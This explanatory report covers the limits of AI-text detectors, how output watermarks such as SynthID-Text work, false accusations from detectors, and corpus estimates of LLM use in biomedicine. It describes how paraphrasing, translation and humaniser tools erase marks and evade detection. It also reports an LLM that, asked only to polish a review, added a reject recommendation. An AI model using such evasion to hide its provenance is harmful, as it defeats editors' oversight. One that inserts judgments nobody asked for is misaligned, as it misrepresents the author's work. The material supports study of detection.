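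Detector builders may also have set their thresholds more cautiously for science. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction and missed 5% of the imitated fiction. It flagged 1% of the human scientific passages and missed 29% of the imitations. A threshold that is stricter for fiction than for science would produce this pattern. If so, Originality.ai could catch more scientific imitations, but it would also falsely accuse more scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages in any genre, so their results don't show whether they face the same trade-off.

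### A limit on every detector

Better engineering could improve all these numbers, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on how much human and machine writing overlap.

The measure of overlap is the total variation distance, or TV. Let *P*ₕ(*x*) be the probability that a human source produces the text *x*, and *P*ₘ(*x*) the probability that a machine source does. Then

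TV = ½ × Σ |*P*ₘ(*x*) − *P*ₕ(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. That matters here because a detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a set of texts that it will flag.

The area under a detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures its performance. The curve plots the share of machine text the detector catches against the share of human text it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

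At any threshold, the share of machine text caught can exceed the share of human text flagged by at most TV. The highest possible curve therefore starts at TV, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. Working out the area under that curve gives the result of Sadasivan and colleagues:

area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and LLM-generated text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An area of 0.9 would require a distance of at least 0.55.

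Suppose human and machine abstracts differ only in how often they end by calling for further research, which 40% of the human ones and 60% of the machine ones do. TV is then 0.2. The best possible detector flags the abstracts that end this way, catching 60% of the machine abstracts and wrongly flagging 40% of the human ones. Its area is 0.60, somewhat below the limit. According to *Who Wrote This?*, if half of the texts are machine-written, no detector can have an average error below (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% here.

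A journal that cares about false accusations should judge a detector by how much machine text it catches at a low false positive rate, rather than by the area under the whole ROC curve. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine text. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

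The limit follows from arithmetic, but the size of TV, and whether it shrinks as models improve, can be disputed. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely, and they offer two experiments in support. In the first, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences whose true probabilities they knew, and TV fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. There are too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV again fell as the models grew. But this grouping discards most of the differences between two texts, and can only make TV look smaller than it is.

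GPT-2 is also a poor guide to current models. Its developers trained it only to predict text, so a larger version came closer to the text it had learned from. Companies train today's chat models further, to give answers that people prefer, and this seems to give them a recognisable style. Epoch AI's passages from 2026, generated with plain prompts, were easier to detect than one would expect if better models were always harder to detect.

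The same test gives a rough estimate of TV for imitated science. Pangram caught 75% of the scientific imitations and flagged none of the human scientific passages. The difference between those two rates cannot exceed TV, so TV must be about 0.75 or more for passages like these, or above 0.6 after allowing for sampling error. A TV of 0.75 would allow an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.97. The theorem therefore still allows accurate detection today, but if models come to imitate scientific writing much more closely, no improvement in detectors will make up for it.

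TV also has no single value, as *Who Wrote This?* points out, because human writing has no single distribution. A mathematician proving a lemma and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text, as do two models or one model given two prompts. The difference available to a detector could therefore be large for one pair of human writer and model and very small for another.

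### More text makes small differences visible

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but argue that it is too pessimistic in practice, because a detector often has more than one sample. For example, a single post may reveal almost nothing about whether a Twitter account is a bot, but the account has thousands of posts to examine.

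In the example of abstracts that call for further research, the detector is right 60% of the time when it sees one abstract. If it sees 25 abstracts known to come from the same source, it can judge by whether most of them end with that call, and it will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 abstracts, that rises to about 98%. The individual abstracts are as similar as before, but large collections of them are much easier to tell apart. Chakraborty and colleagues find that the number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples that number.

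They also tested this on news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs, with machine-written versions from GPT-2 and other models of the time. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its area under the ROC curve from 0.73 to 0.97. Several detectors also did better on longer passages. Performance fell by around 15% when a program had paraphrased the machine text, but longer passages still improved it.

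The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues set a limit on detector performance for a given TV, and Chakraborty and colleagues explain how extra text raises TV. For a manuscript, the relevant TV is between whole human papers and whole machine papers, which could be much larger than the TV between paragraphs.

The Twitter example is a poor match for a single paper. A paper's several hundred sentences are not independent samples, because they share an author, a topic and stock phrases. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that detection then needs more text. They also assume that all the samples come from one source, whereas a manuscript may have a methods section by a student, a discussion by an LLM and an abstract that three people have revised. An editor judging one paper cannot ask for more papers like it, so the limit of Sadasivan and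 colleagues is the better guide, although nobody knows TV at the length of a full paper. The Florida clones were of full papers, and the detectors still did much worse once the vocabulary changed, so length alone does not guarantee success.

The reply applies better when an editor has many texts from one suspected source, such as a batch of submissions from a paper mill. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* found that most of the disguises it tested evaded standard detectors but left traces of a consistent style, and it recommends judging many documents together instead of one at a time.

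Detectors can also examine ideas rather than wording. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes one that looks for machine-generated ideas in a document. It wrongly flagged one of 10,000 web pages from 2019. Paraphrasing should harm it less than it harms detectors that rely on wording, because the ideas stay the same, but paraphrasing still hurt its performance more than any other alteration did. Such a detector might pass a paper in which a chemist had an LLM write up her own experiment, but like the others, it would also pass a paper whose author made up the experiment himself.

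### Output watermarks

An LLM provider can also make its text easier to identify on purpose. In terms of the theory, an output watermark increases TV for anyone who knows what to look for. (It is unrelated to the hidden-phrase test, in which conference organisers place an invisible instruction in a manuscript to catch LLM reviewers.)

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the best-known watermarking scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. Readers don't notice because the lists change at every step. Someone who knows the rule can rebuild each list and count the green tokens in a text.

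Let *γ* be the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, *m* the number of tokens in the text and *G* the number that are green. The test statistic, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out in this form, is

*z* = (*G* − *γm*) / √(*mγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 has a *z* of 4.2, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach by chance. In a text of 50 tokens, the same share of green tokens gives a *z* of 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach.

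The chance of a false positive depends on the threshold for *z* and hardly at all on how the author writes. Someone with a plain style or limited English is no more likely than anyone else to pick words from a secret list, which is an advantage over detectors that judge style. A stronger preference for green tokens makes the mark easier to detect but can distort the text.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid that distortion. In an example by Sebastian Raschka (2026), a model has begun a sentence with "The weather today is cold and" and gives "grey" a probability of 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05. Normally, one word would be drawn at random according to these probabilities. SynthID-Text instead draws several candidates this way and compares them in a knockout tournament. Each candidate gets a score based on a secret key and the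 few preceding words, the higher score wins each pairing, and the overall winner goes into the text. The scores favour different words in different sentences, so on average the model uses each word about as often as before. To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores and tests whether the chosen words score higher than expected by chance.

According to Nature Asia, one of SynthID-Text's two modes gives up some quality for a stronger watermark. The other did not reduce quality in about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini.

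Both schemes work only where the model has more than one plausible next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Factual passages and code therefore carry a weaker watermark. A full paper probably has enough free choices to make up for this, but a short abstract full of numbers may not.

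### Watermarks in use in 2026

For several years, most text watermarks were proposals or experiments. This changed in 2026 because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August as the start date, and AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reports that systems already on the market have until the end of the year.

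Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide to watermark text from its Claude models. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including older ones, some of which have less reliable marks. On 5 October, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. The editing service Vappingo says that OpenAI's coverage depends on the product and location, and that developers who use OpenAI's models through the API have to switch the watermark on.

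Coverage is therefore wide but has gaps. Much of the text that journals receive comes from outside the EU, and anyone can download an open model and run it without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that watermarking would have to apply to all the major models to prevent misuse. Anthropic also warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can leave no mark to detect. If, for illustration, 40% of all submissions were machine-written and a readable mark survived in 30% of those, about 32% of the unmarked submissions would still be machine-written.

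Journals also can't read watermarks on their own. Each provider has its own key, so a journal would need access to several detectors. In December, Anthropic's was in private preview for groups such as regulators, media and independent researchers, and Vappingo reports that OpenAI limits its own to approved researchers and expert organisations. Testing without the key is difficult. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to establish from outside whether Claude was watermarked by sending it many specially designed prompts. A published test found no sign of a watermark in ten set-ups, although Anthropic states that the model carries one. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model refused some versions of the prompt more often than others, which broke a condition set in advance and left the planned analysis inconclusive. An editor would have only the manuscript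 to work from, whereas Desyatirikov could query the model as often as he liked.

A journal that finds a watermark still has to interpret it. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If an author asks Claude only to correct her grammar, the changed words may be too few to detect. But if she writes her paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, and the paper will carry the watermark throughout.

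## Polished text and wrongful accusations

Whether an author may have Claude translate her paper from Portuguese depends on where she submits it. Many journals and conferences let authors use an LLM to improve wording but not to supply content, and they draw the line in different places. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of three leading machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS doesn't ask authors to document spell checking, grammar suggestions or editing help. ICML allows authors to use generative AI in writing and research. ICLR requires them to declare any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form. Reviewers face stricter rules than authors because they handle confidential manuscripts and the conferences want their own judgement.

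### From proofreading to writing

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track sorted common uses of an LLM by whether their policy allowed them. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permissible. Generating a passage from a one-sentence plan and letting an LLM change the paper's claims or reasoning were clearly impermissible. Four uses were borderline: heavy line editing, reorganising paragraphs, several rounds of revision alternating between a person and an LLM, and translation.

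This range has no natural break, and it mixes the LLM's share of the words with its share of the ideas. An LLM that translates a paper well chooses every word but adds no ideas. An LLM that expands a reviewer's ten-word note into a paragraph has to add some reasons that weren't in the note.

Detectors respond mainly to wording, but these rules are mostly about who did the thinking, so a detector can flag someone who followed the rules and miss someone who broke them. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe a reviewer who writes a full assessment and asks an LLM to correct the English, which most venues allow. Another reviewer breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but writes every word of the review himself. A detector would probably rate the first review as more likely to be LLM-generated.

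### Five levels of help

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (ICML 2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues measured how detectors respond along this range. They studied peer reviews rather than papers because many venues let reviewers use an LLM only for polishing. They started from 3,499 reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier and had LLMs produce other versions with different amounts of human input, for a total of 50,156 reviews.

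The table gives the share of reviews that the two commercial detectors labelled "AI". The machine-assisted rows come from the harder part of the test, which used five LLMs and at least four prompts for each level.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's key points, with access to the paper | 92.6% | 89.4% |
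| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| An LLM wrote it from the same material plus general advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Overall, Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. The second row shows the problem, because a rule that allows polishing allows all of those reviews. To limit the LLM to polishing, the team gave it only the human review, told it to improve grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the meaning, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. They also checked the flagged reviews by hand and found no new technical content.

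NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every review had been polished by an LLM, a 3% error rate would have meant more than 2,250 wrongful accusations. The error rate depends on which LLM polished the text. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open model. For GPTZero, the figures were 1.3% and 9.2%.

GPTZero called most of the polished reviews "mixed" and only 10.5% "human", whereas Pangram called 74.7% of them "human". An editor could therefore treat "mixed" as permitted and act only on "AI", as the table does. But reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's key points deserve the "mixed" label at least as much as polished ones, and Pangram gave it to only 5.8% of them. Most venues would probably not call this expansion polishing, since the reviews averaged 679 words and the key points 163. The reviewer had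 still supplied the main judgements, and an editor can't tell that from an "AI" label.

The three open-source detectors did worse. The best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, caught about 70% of the generated reviews in the harder test and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones. Giving it the paper as context raised both figures. A classifier that the team trained on reviews alone flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when it had seen the same LLMs in training, but 11.5% of the reviews polished by Qwen when Qwen was left out of the training data. A conference cannot know in advance which models its reviewers will use, so it could not rely on the lower figure.

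Some reviewers who want an LLM only to polish their draft get back a review with new content. LLMs added content more often when the reviewer attached the paper, left out the instruction to preserve content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. In one example, the reviewer had written that some of the results "look good", and the polished version contained a recommendation to reject the paper. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews with such unintended additions as "AI".

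When the team accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly on 100 reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "human", 11 "mixed" and none "AI". When they translated English reviews into another language and back with two different translation programs, Pangram labelled at least 1% as "AI", and 4.5% in one set-up. This test is only a stand-in for a reviewer who drafts in Japanese or German, but it suggests that translation carries a higher risk of an "AI" label than correcting grammar does.

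### Ten thousand mixed texts

The base-rate formula uses a single false positive rate for all acceptable texts, so an editor who allows polishing has to average the rates for polished and untouched texts. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews: 1,000 that LLMs generated, 6,000 that people wrote and LLMs polished, and 3,000 that people wrote unaided. At the rates Saha and colleagues found, the detectors would flag the following numbers of reviews.

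| Kind of review | Number | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 983 | 958 |
| Polished | 6,000 | 186 | 204 |
| Untouched | 3,000 | 0 | 30 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | | **84%** | **80%** |

The average false positive rate is 2.1% for Pangram and 2.6% for GPTZero. A conference that had tested Pangram only on untouched reviews would expect no wrongful accusations but make 186. If the organisers also acted on "mixed" verdicts, Pangram would flag about 1,500 polished reviews and GPTZero about 5,400.

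The share of correct flags falls as violations become rarer. If LLMs generated only 100 of the 10,000 reviews, and two thirds of the rest were polished, Pangram would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 205, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

These rates apply to short reviews, not whole papers. The reviews averaged about 350 words, so most fitted into one Pangram window, whereas a 9,000-word paper has about 30. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3.1% of windows, it would flag about one in a polished paper, far too few for a rejection. Some papers could still be rejected if the errors cluster in them, but Saha and colleagues point out that their single-window reviews can't show whether this happens.

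The rates also depend heavily on what counts as polishing. Karr and colleagues had an LLM refine abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates were 80% and 49%. The prompts explain at least part of the difference from the 3% for reviews. Karr's team asked the LLM to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, whereas Saha's team asked it to preserve as much as possible. Many authors probably use prompts closer to Karr's. If the 6,000 polished reviews were flagged as often as Karr's older abstracts, Pangram would wrongly flag about 3,900 of them, and only one flag in five would be right.

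Authors who want to hide machine writing can use a humaniser, a program that paraphrases text to evade detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their LLM-written abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each caught fewer than 4%. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. The same product worked less well on machine-written reviews, of which Pangram still labelled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "mixed". The detector versions and kinds of text differed, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Humanisers can also increase the risk of accusation for people who have followed the rules. After Saha's team ran polished reviews through the program, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3% to 65.6%.

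### The NeurIPS 2026 rejections

In a rare case, organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track used a detector to reject many papers and published their reasoning. Authors could use AI in their research, but when writing the final paper they could use it only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs argued that machine-written text can differ significantly from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it.

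With Pangram's default windows, 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 90%, and 28.2% scored 100%, meaning that Pangram flagged every window. The chairs found the 28.2% surprisingly high. To check whether Pangram tends to flag argumentative prose, they compared the submissions with papers from FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability, which resemble position papers. None of the FAccT papers from 2022 reached 50%, and only 1% of those from 2025 did. In the position paper track, the share scoring at least 90% had been 11.9% a year earlier. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, that share rose from 0.8% to 9.3% over the same year.

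The chairs then switched to windows of about 100 words, which reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% to 12.7%. They also took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite it in the ways they had listed. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden versions and none of the permissible ones. When the LLM only completed a passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the LLM had written 20% or less of it.

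Finally, the chairs set these rules, using the scores from the shorter windows.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejection, normally without appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper desk-rejected | Rejection, normally without appeal | 79 |
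| At least 50% | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejection, normally without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors supplied evidence by 15 June | 123 |

The chairs therefore desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of all submissions, and asked for evidence on another 123, mainly a version history showing the paper before and after the use of AI. More than 77 papers scored at least 90%, so the chairs presumably counted some of them under the second and third rules.

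In their defence, the chairs acknowledged that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule. They argued that the research community should not have to do the work of telling the two apart, and that heavy users should keep records of how they worked. Their thresholds were also cautious in one respect, because a paper needed flags on most of its windows. Saha and colleagues write that, for this reason, their findings need not contradict the chairs' decisions. The 2025 FAccT papers offer some further support, because hardly any scored above 50% even though many of their authors had probably polished the text with an LLM.

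The test on ten passages is the weakest part of the case. If Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of line-edited passages, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of ten. The chairs also edited the passages only with GPT-5.5. In the tests on reviews, Pangram made the fewest errors on text polished by GPT-5, another OpenAI model, so other LLMs might have produced more false positives. A better test would have used several LLMs to edit and translate all 159 FAccT papers from 2022, and then had Pangram score each paper as a whole.

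Two of the additional conditions also depend on the detector more than they appear to. An author whose style or editing habits lead to a false flag on one paper may well be falsely flagged on the next, so a second rejection adds less evidence than it seems to. An author who truthfully declared that she had used no AI also faced a cut-off of 50%, while one who admitted some use faced 80% or 90%. A false declaration is a good reason to reject a paper, but the chairs relied largely on Pangram to decide which declarations were false.

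Others objected to the tool itself. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a debate, set off by a rejected author's complaint on Reddit, about circular reasoning and the fairness of relying on a closed-source detector. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make a related point about detector scores in general. An author told that her paper scored 0.87 has nothing to rebut, because a score is not a claim about what she did. She would have the same problem if a more accurate detector gave her that score.

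Of the 301 papers affected, 59% had no ordinary route of appeal. For the rest, authors bore the burden of proof, though the policy had not told them to keep drafts. The chairs said they would consider other kinds of evidence, but someone who overwrote a single file each day might have had little to send. Most of the rejected papers probably did contain a great deal of machine-generated wording. Rejection is harder to defend when an author wrote a full draft in another language and had an LLM translate it, a use the chairs called borderline. An appeal would have given that author a chance to explain.

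Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that a venue decide, before it sees any cases, what share of people who followed the rules it is willing to flag. The venue would then have people and LLMs produce texts in both permitted and forbidden ways, and measure how many of each kind the detector flags. A report might give a 0.38 probability of forbidden drafting instead of "AI detected", with a warning that the estimate is unreliable for texts under 300 words. The result could also be "insufficient evidence". Authors would know what they were accused of and how often such accusations are wrong, though the detector would be no better at separating polished from generated text.

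### Writers of English as a second language

People who write in a second language have reason to worry about detectors, because their unaided prose may resemble machine writing and they have more to gain from polishing it with an LLM.

In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. According to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), Chinese students wrote those essays, and the same detectors flagged only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Limited vocabulary seems to have been an important cause. A later version of the study, in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that when ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, they became more predictable and the detectors flagged them much more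 often.

The two groups of essays also differed in age, topic and setting, and commercial detectors have changed greatly since then. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite pattern, with essays by non-native speakers harder for a language model to predict than essays by native schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. The team tested three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. For journals that publish in English, this shows only that such bias is not inevitable, since the non-native English essays were still more predictable than the native ones when the team measured them with a newer model.

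Turnitin also responded to the 2023 findings, reporting a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Many abstracts are shorter than that. The same paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, though the evidence that people and detectors mistake their style for a machine's is so far only anecdotal.

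*Style as a Confound* has much more data on academic English, because an editing service supplied both the original and edited versions of non-native authors' manuscripts. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple method based on how predictable the text is. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Authors therefore can't protect themselves by hiring an editor, because they don't know which detector a journal will run. The study includes no native writers for comparison and tests no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing service.

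The most relevant test for journals combines both worries. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) used 72 abstracts published by 2021, half by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries (the "native" group) and half by authors elsewhere (the "non-native" group). GPTZero flagged none of the originals. Two LLMs then each edited every abstract for clarity. GPTZero rated 25% of the polished abstracts from the non-native group as 100% machine-written, compared with 11% from the native group. That is 18 abstracts against 8, and each original appears twice, so the difference could easily be smaller or larger in a bigger sample. An author's institution is also only a rough guide to their first language. Still, the detector may have been unfair on polished text even though it looked fair on the originals, and a test of the originals alone would have missed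 this.

A detector that is equally accurate on polished text by native and non-native authors would still wrongly accuse more non-native authors if they polish more often. Suppose it wrongly flags 3.1% of polished texts in both groups and never flags unpolished ones. If 80% of non-native authors and 40% of native authors polish their text, it will wrongly accuse 2.5% of non-native authors and 1.2% of native authors. To avoid this, a journal would need either a detector that reliably passes polished text or a rule that doesn't depend on whether a person or an LLM chose the words.

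### Rejecting bad papers for being bad

In December 2026, Munger suggested such a rule, arguing that editors should reject bad AI-written papers because they are bad. Editors already have full discretion over desk rejections, and they can tell an author that the prose falls below the journal's standard without mentioning AI. Munger's main concern is time. He estimates that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a first decision takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' own time. He is now much less likely to review for journals that send him poor machine-written papers.

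Under this rule, nobody has to prove how an author worked. A chemist would not be penalized for polishing a paper that is clear and correct, and an author who disagrees with a rejection can at least use the text to dispute it. Munger is helping to edit a special issue whose editors assume that authors use AI at every stage, but require them to verify its output and produce good work.

Munger thinks it plausible, in the short run, to run every paper through Pangram and let journals decide what to do with the scores. He considers Pangram nearly always right about ordinary machine prose. For people who dislike that idea, he suggests rejecting papers for bad prose as a middle ground. His colleague Drew Dimmery, for example, worries that journals that build a detector into their procedures will keep it long after it has stopped working well.

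Judging papers by their prose can also harm the people whom detectors treat unfairly. A strict standard could penalise a scientist who writes awkward English without help, and a scientist who has an LLM fix her English might sound too much like one. An editor who thinks he recognises machine writing may also be acting as a detector with no known error rate. The rule works better if "bad" means that the argument is empty or the claims are unclear, rather than that the style is irritating.

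It also depends on bad papers being easy to recognise. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, a journal editor reports that the desk-rejection rate rose to 75% as poor machine-written submissions arrived, but that they added little work because they were so easy to spot. The editor asks what will happen when competent researchers use LLMs to produce manuscripts good enough to pass both editor and reviewers. Munger's rule would rightly accept those manuscripts if they report sound work, but it would also accept a well-written paper about a survey that nobody carried out.

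## Vocabulary shifts and fabricated references: what can be counted across the literature

Wrongful accusations happen because editors have to judge individual authors. Measuring how common LLM use has become doesn't require such judgments. It requires only a corpus estimate, which is an estimate of how many texts in a collection were written or edited with LLMs. Evidence far too weak to judge one paper can support this estimate, because small differences become visible over a million papers. References to publications that do not exist, by contrast, turn up in few papers, but each one is good evidence that nobody checked that part of the paper.

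### Counting common words

LLMs use some words more often than people do. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used this difference to estimate LLM use in 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025. They took the full texts from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and kept papers in English with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. In earlier work on abstracts, their group had found 379 words that became markedly more common in 2024. A few of these marker words are conspicuous, such as "delves", but others are as ordinary as "these" and "potential".

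For each word, they calculated the share of papers that use it at least once, fitted a straight line to the 2018 to 2022 figures, and extended the line to 2025 to estimate what the share would have been without LLMs. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% expected from the trend.

Let *b* be the share of abstracts that an LLM helped to write. Let *p* be the share of unaided abstracts that contain the word, *r* the share of LLM-assisted abstracts that do, and *q* the share of all abstracts that do. Then

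*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *br*

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*q* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

Nobody can observe *r*, because nobody knows which abstracts had help. But *r* cannot be more than 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be, so

*b* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

For "these", the bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. As a check, suppose an LLM worked on 25 of 100 abstracts and put "these" into all of them. A third of the other 75, or 25, would contain the word anyway, which makes 50 in total.

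This is the same formula that corrects a detector's flag rate for its errors. The marker word "these" is in effect a poor detector, with a false positive rate of 33% and an unknown false negative rate. The lower bound assumes that every LLM-assisted abstract contains the word. The word is nearly useless for judging a single abstract. If LLMs had helped with 68% of abstracts, "these" would have to appear in 58% of the assisted ones to produce the observed total. Finding it in an abstract would then raise the chance of LLM help only from 68% to 79%.

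One word gives a loose bound because many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count papers that contain at least one word from a set. As they add more common words to the set, nearly every assisted paper contains one, so *r* gets close to 1 and the bound gets close to the true share. But *p* also gets close to 1, which makes the estimate unstable. They tried a range of sets, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate. The bound depends heavily on the set, and the 200 rarest words gave only 11% for abstracts in December 2025.

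The estimate depends on the few papers that contain none of the marker words. In the set they used to compare countries, the share of papers with no marker word fell by about 70%, from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. If using an LLM always adds at least one marker word, LLMs must have been used on roughly 70% of papers. After allowing for the earlier trend, they estimate 68% with this set.

### Nine papers in ten

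With the best set for full papers, the estimate rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and was 89% for December 2025 alone. Longer sections offer more opportunities to use an LLM and more room for the words that LLMs overuse, so Holzwarth and colleagues also compared random passages of 255 words.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
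| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers with signs of LLM help anywhere, even in a single paragraph. For a random passage from the same papers, the estimate is 40%, which may be too low because a short passage can easily contain no marker words. Passages from the discussion were about twice as likely to show LLM help as passages from the methods.

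The estimates for all of 2025 differ widely by country. They were 85% for papers whose first author worked in South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The estimate was 37% for all mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Before 2023, authors in the rest of the world used the marker words less than authors in English-speaking countries did, but by 2025 they used them about equally often, as one would expect if many authors were having their English improved. The national figures are rough. The UK estimate has a standard error of 7 points, and some of the estimates are probably too low because every country had to share one word set.

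### Why earlier estimates were lower

Kobak and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs had been used in at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts. They used the plain gap, *q* − *p*, which for "these" would be 17% instead of 25%. The gap is a valid lower bound, but it leaves out assisted abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. The new method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts. Much of the apparent jump from 13.5% to 89% therefore comes from a tighter bound, the use of full papers instead of abstracts, and another year of growth.

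*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a mixture model, which treats the word frequencies in a collection of papers as a blend of those in human and LLM writing and finds the proportions that fit best. The team applied it to 1,121,912 papers from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and the *Nature* journals, up to September 2024. In that month, the estimated LLM share was 23% for computer-science abstracts and 9% for abstracts in the *Nature* journals.

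A mixture model needs a value for *r*, which researchers get by prompting an LLM to produce sample texts. If those samples contain more marker words than authors' final text does, *r* is too high and the estimate of *b* is too low. The estimate can change a lot with the prompt and the model. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams using this approach estimated 18% and 35% for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

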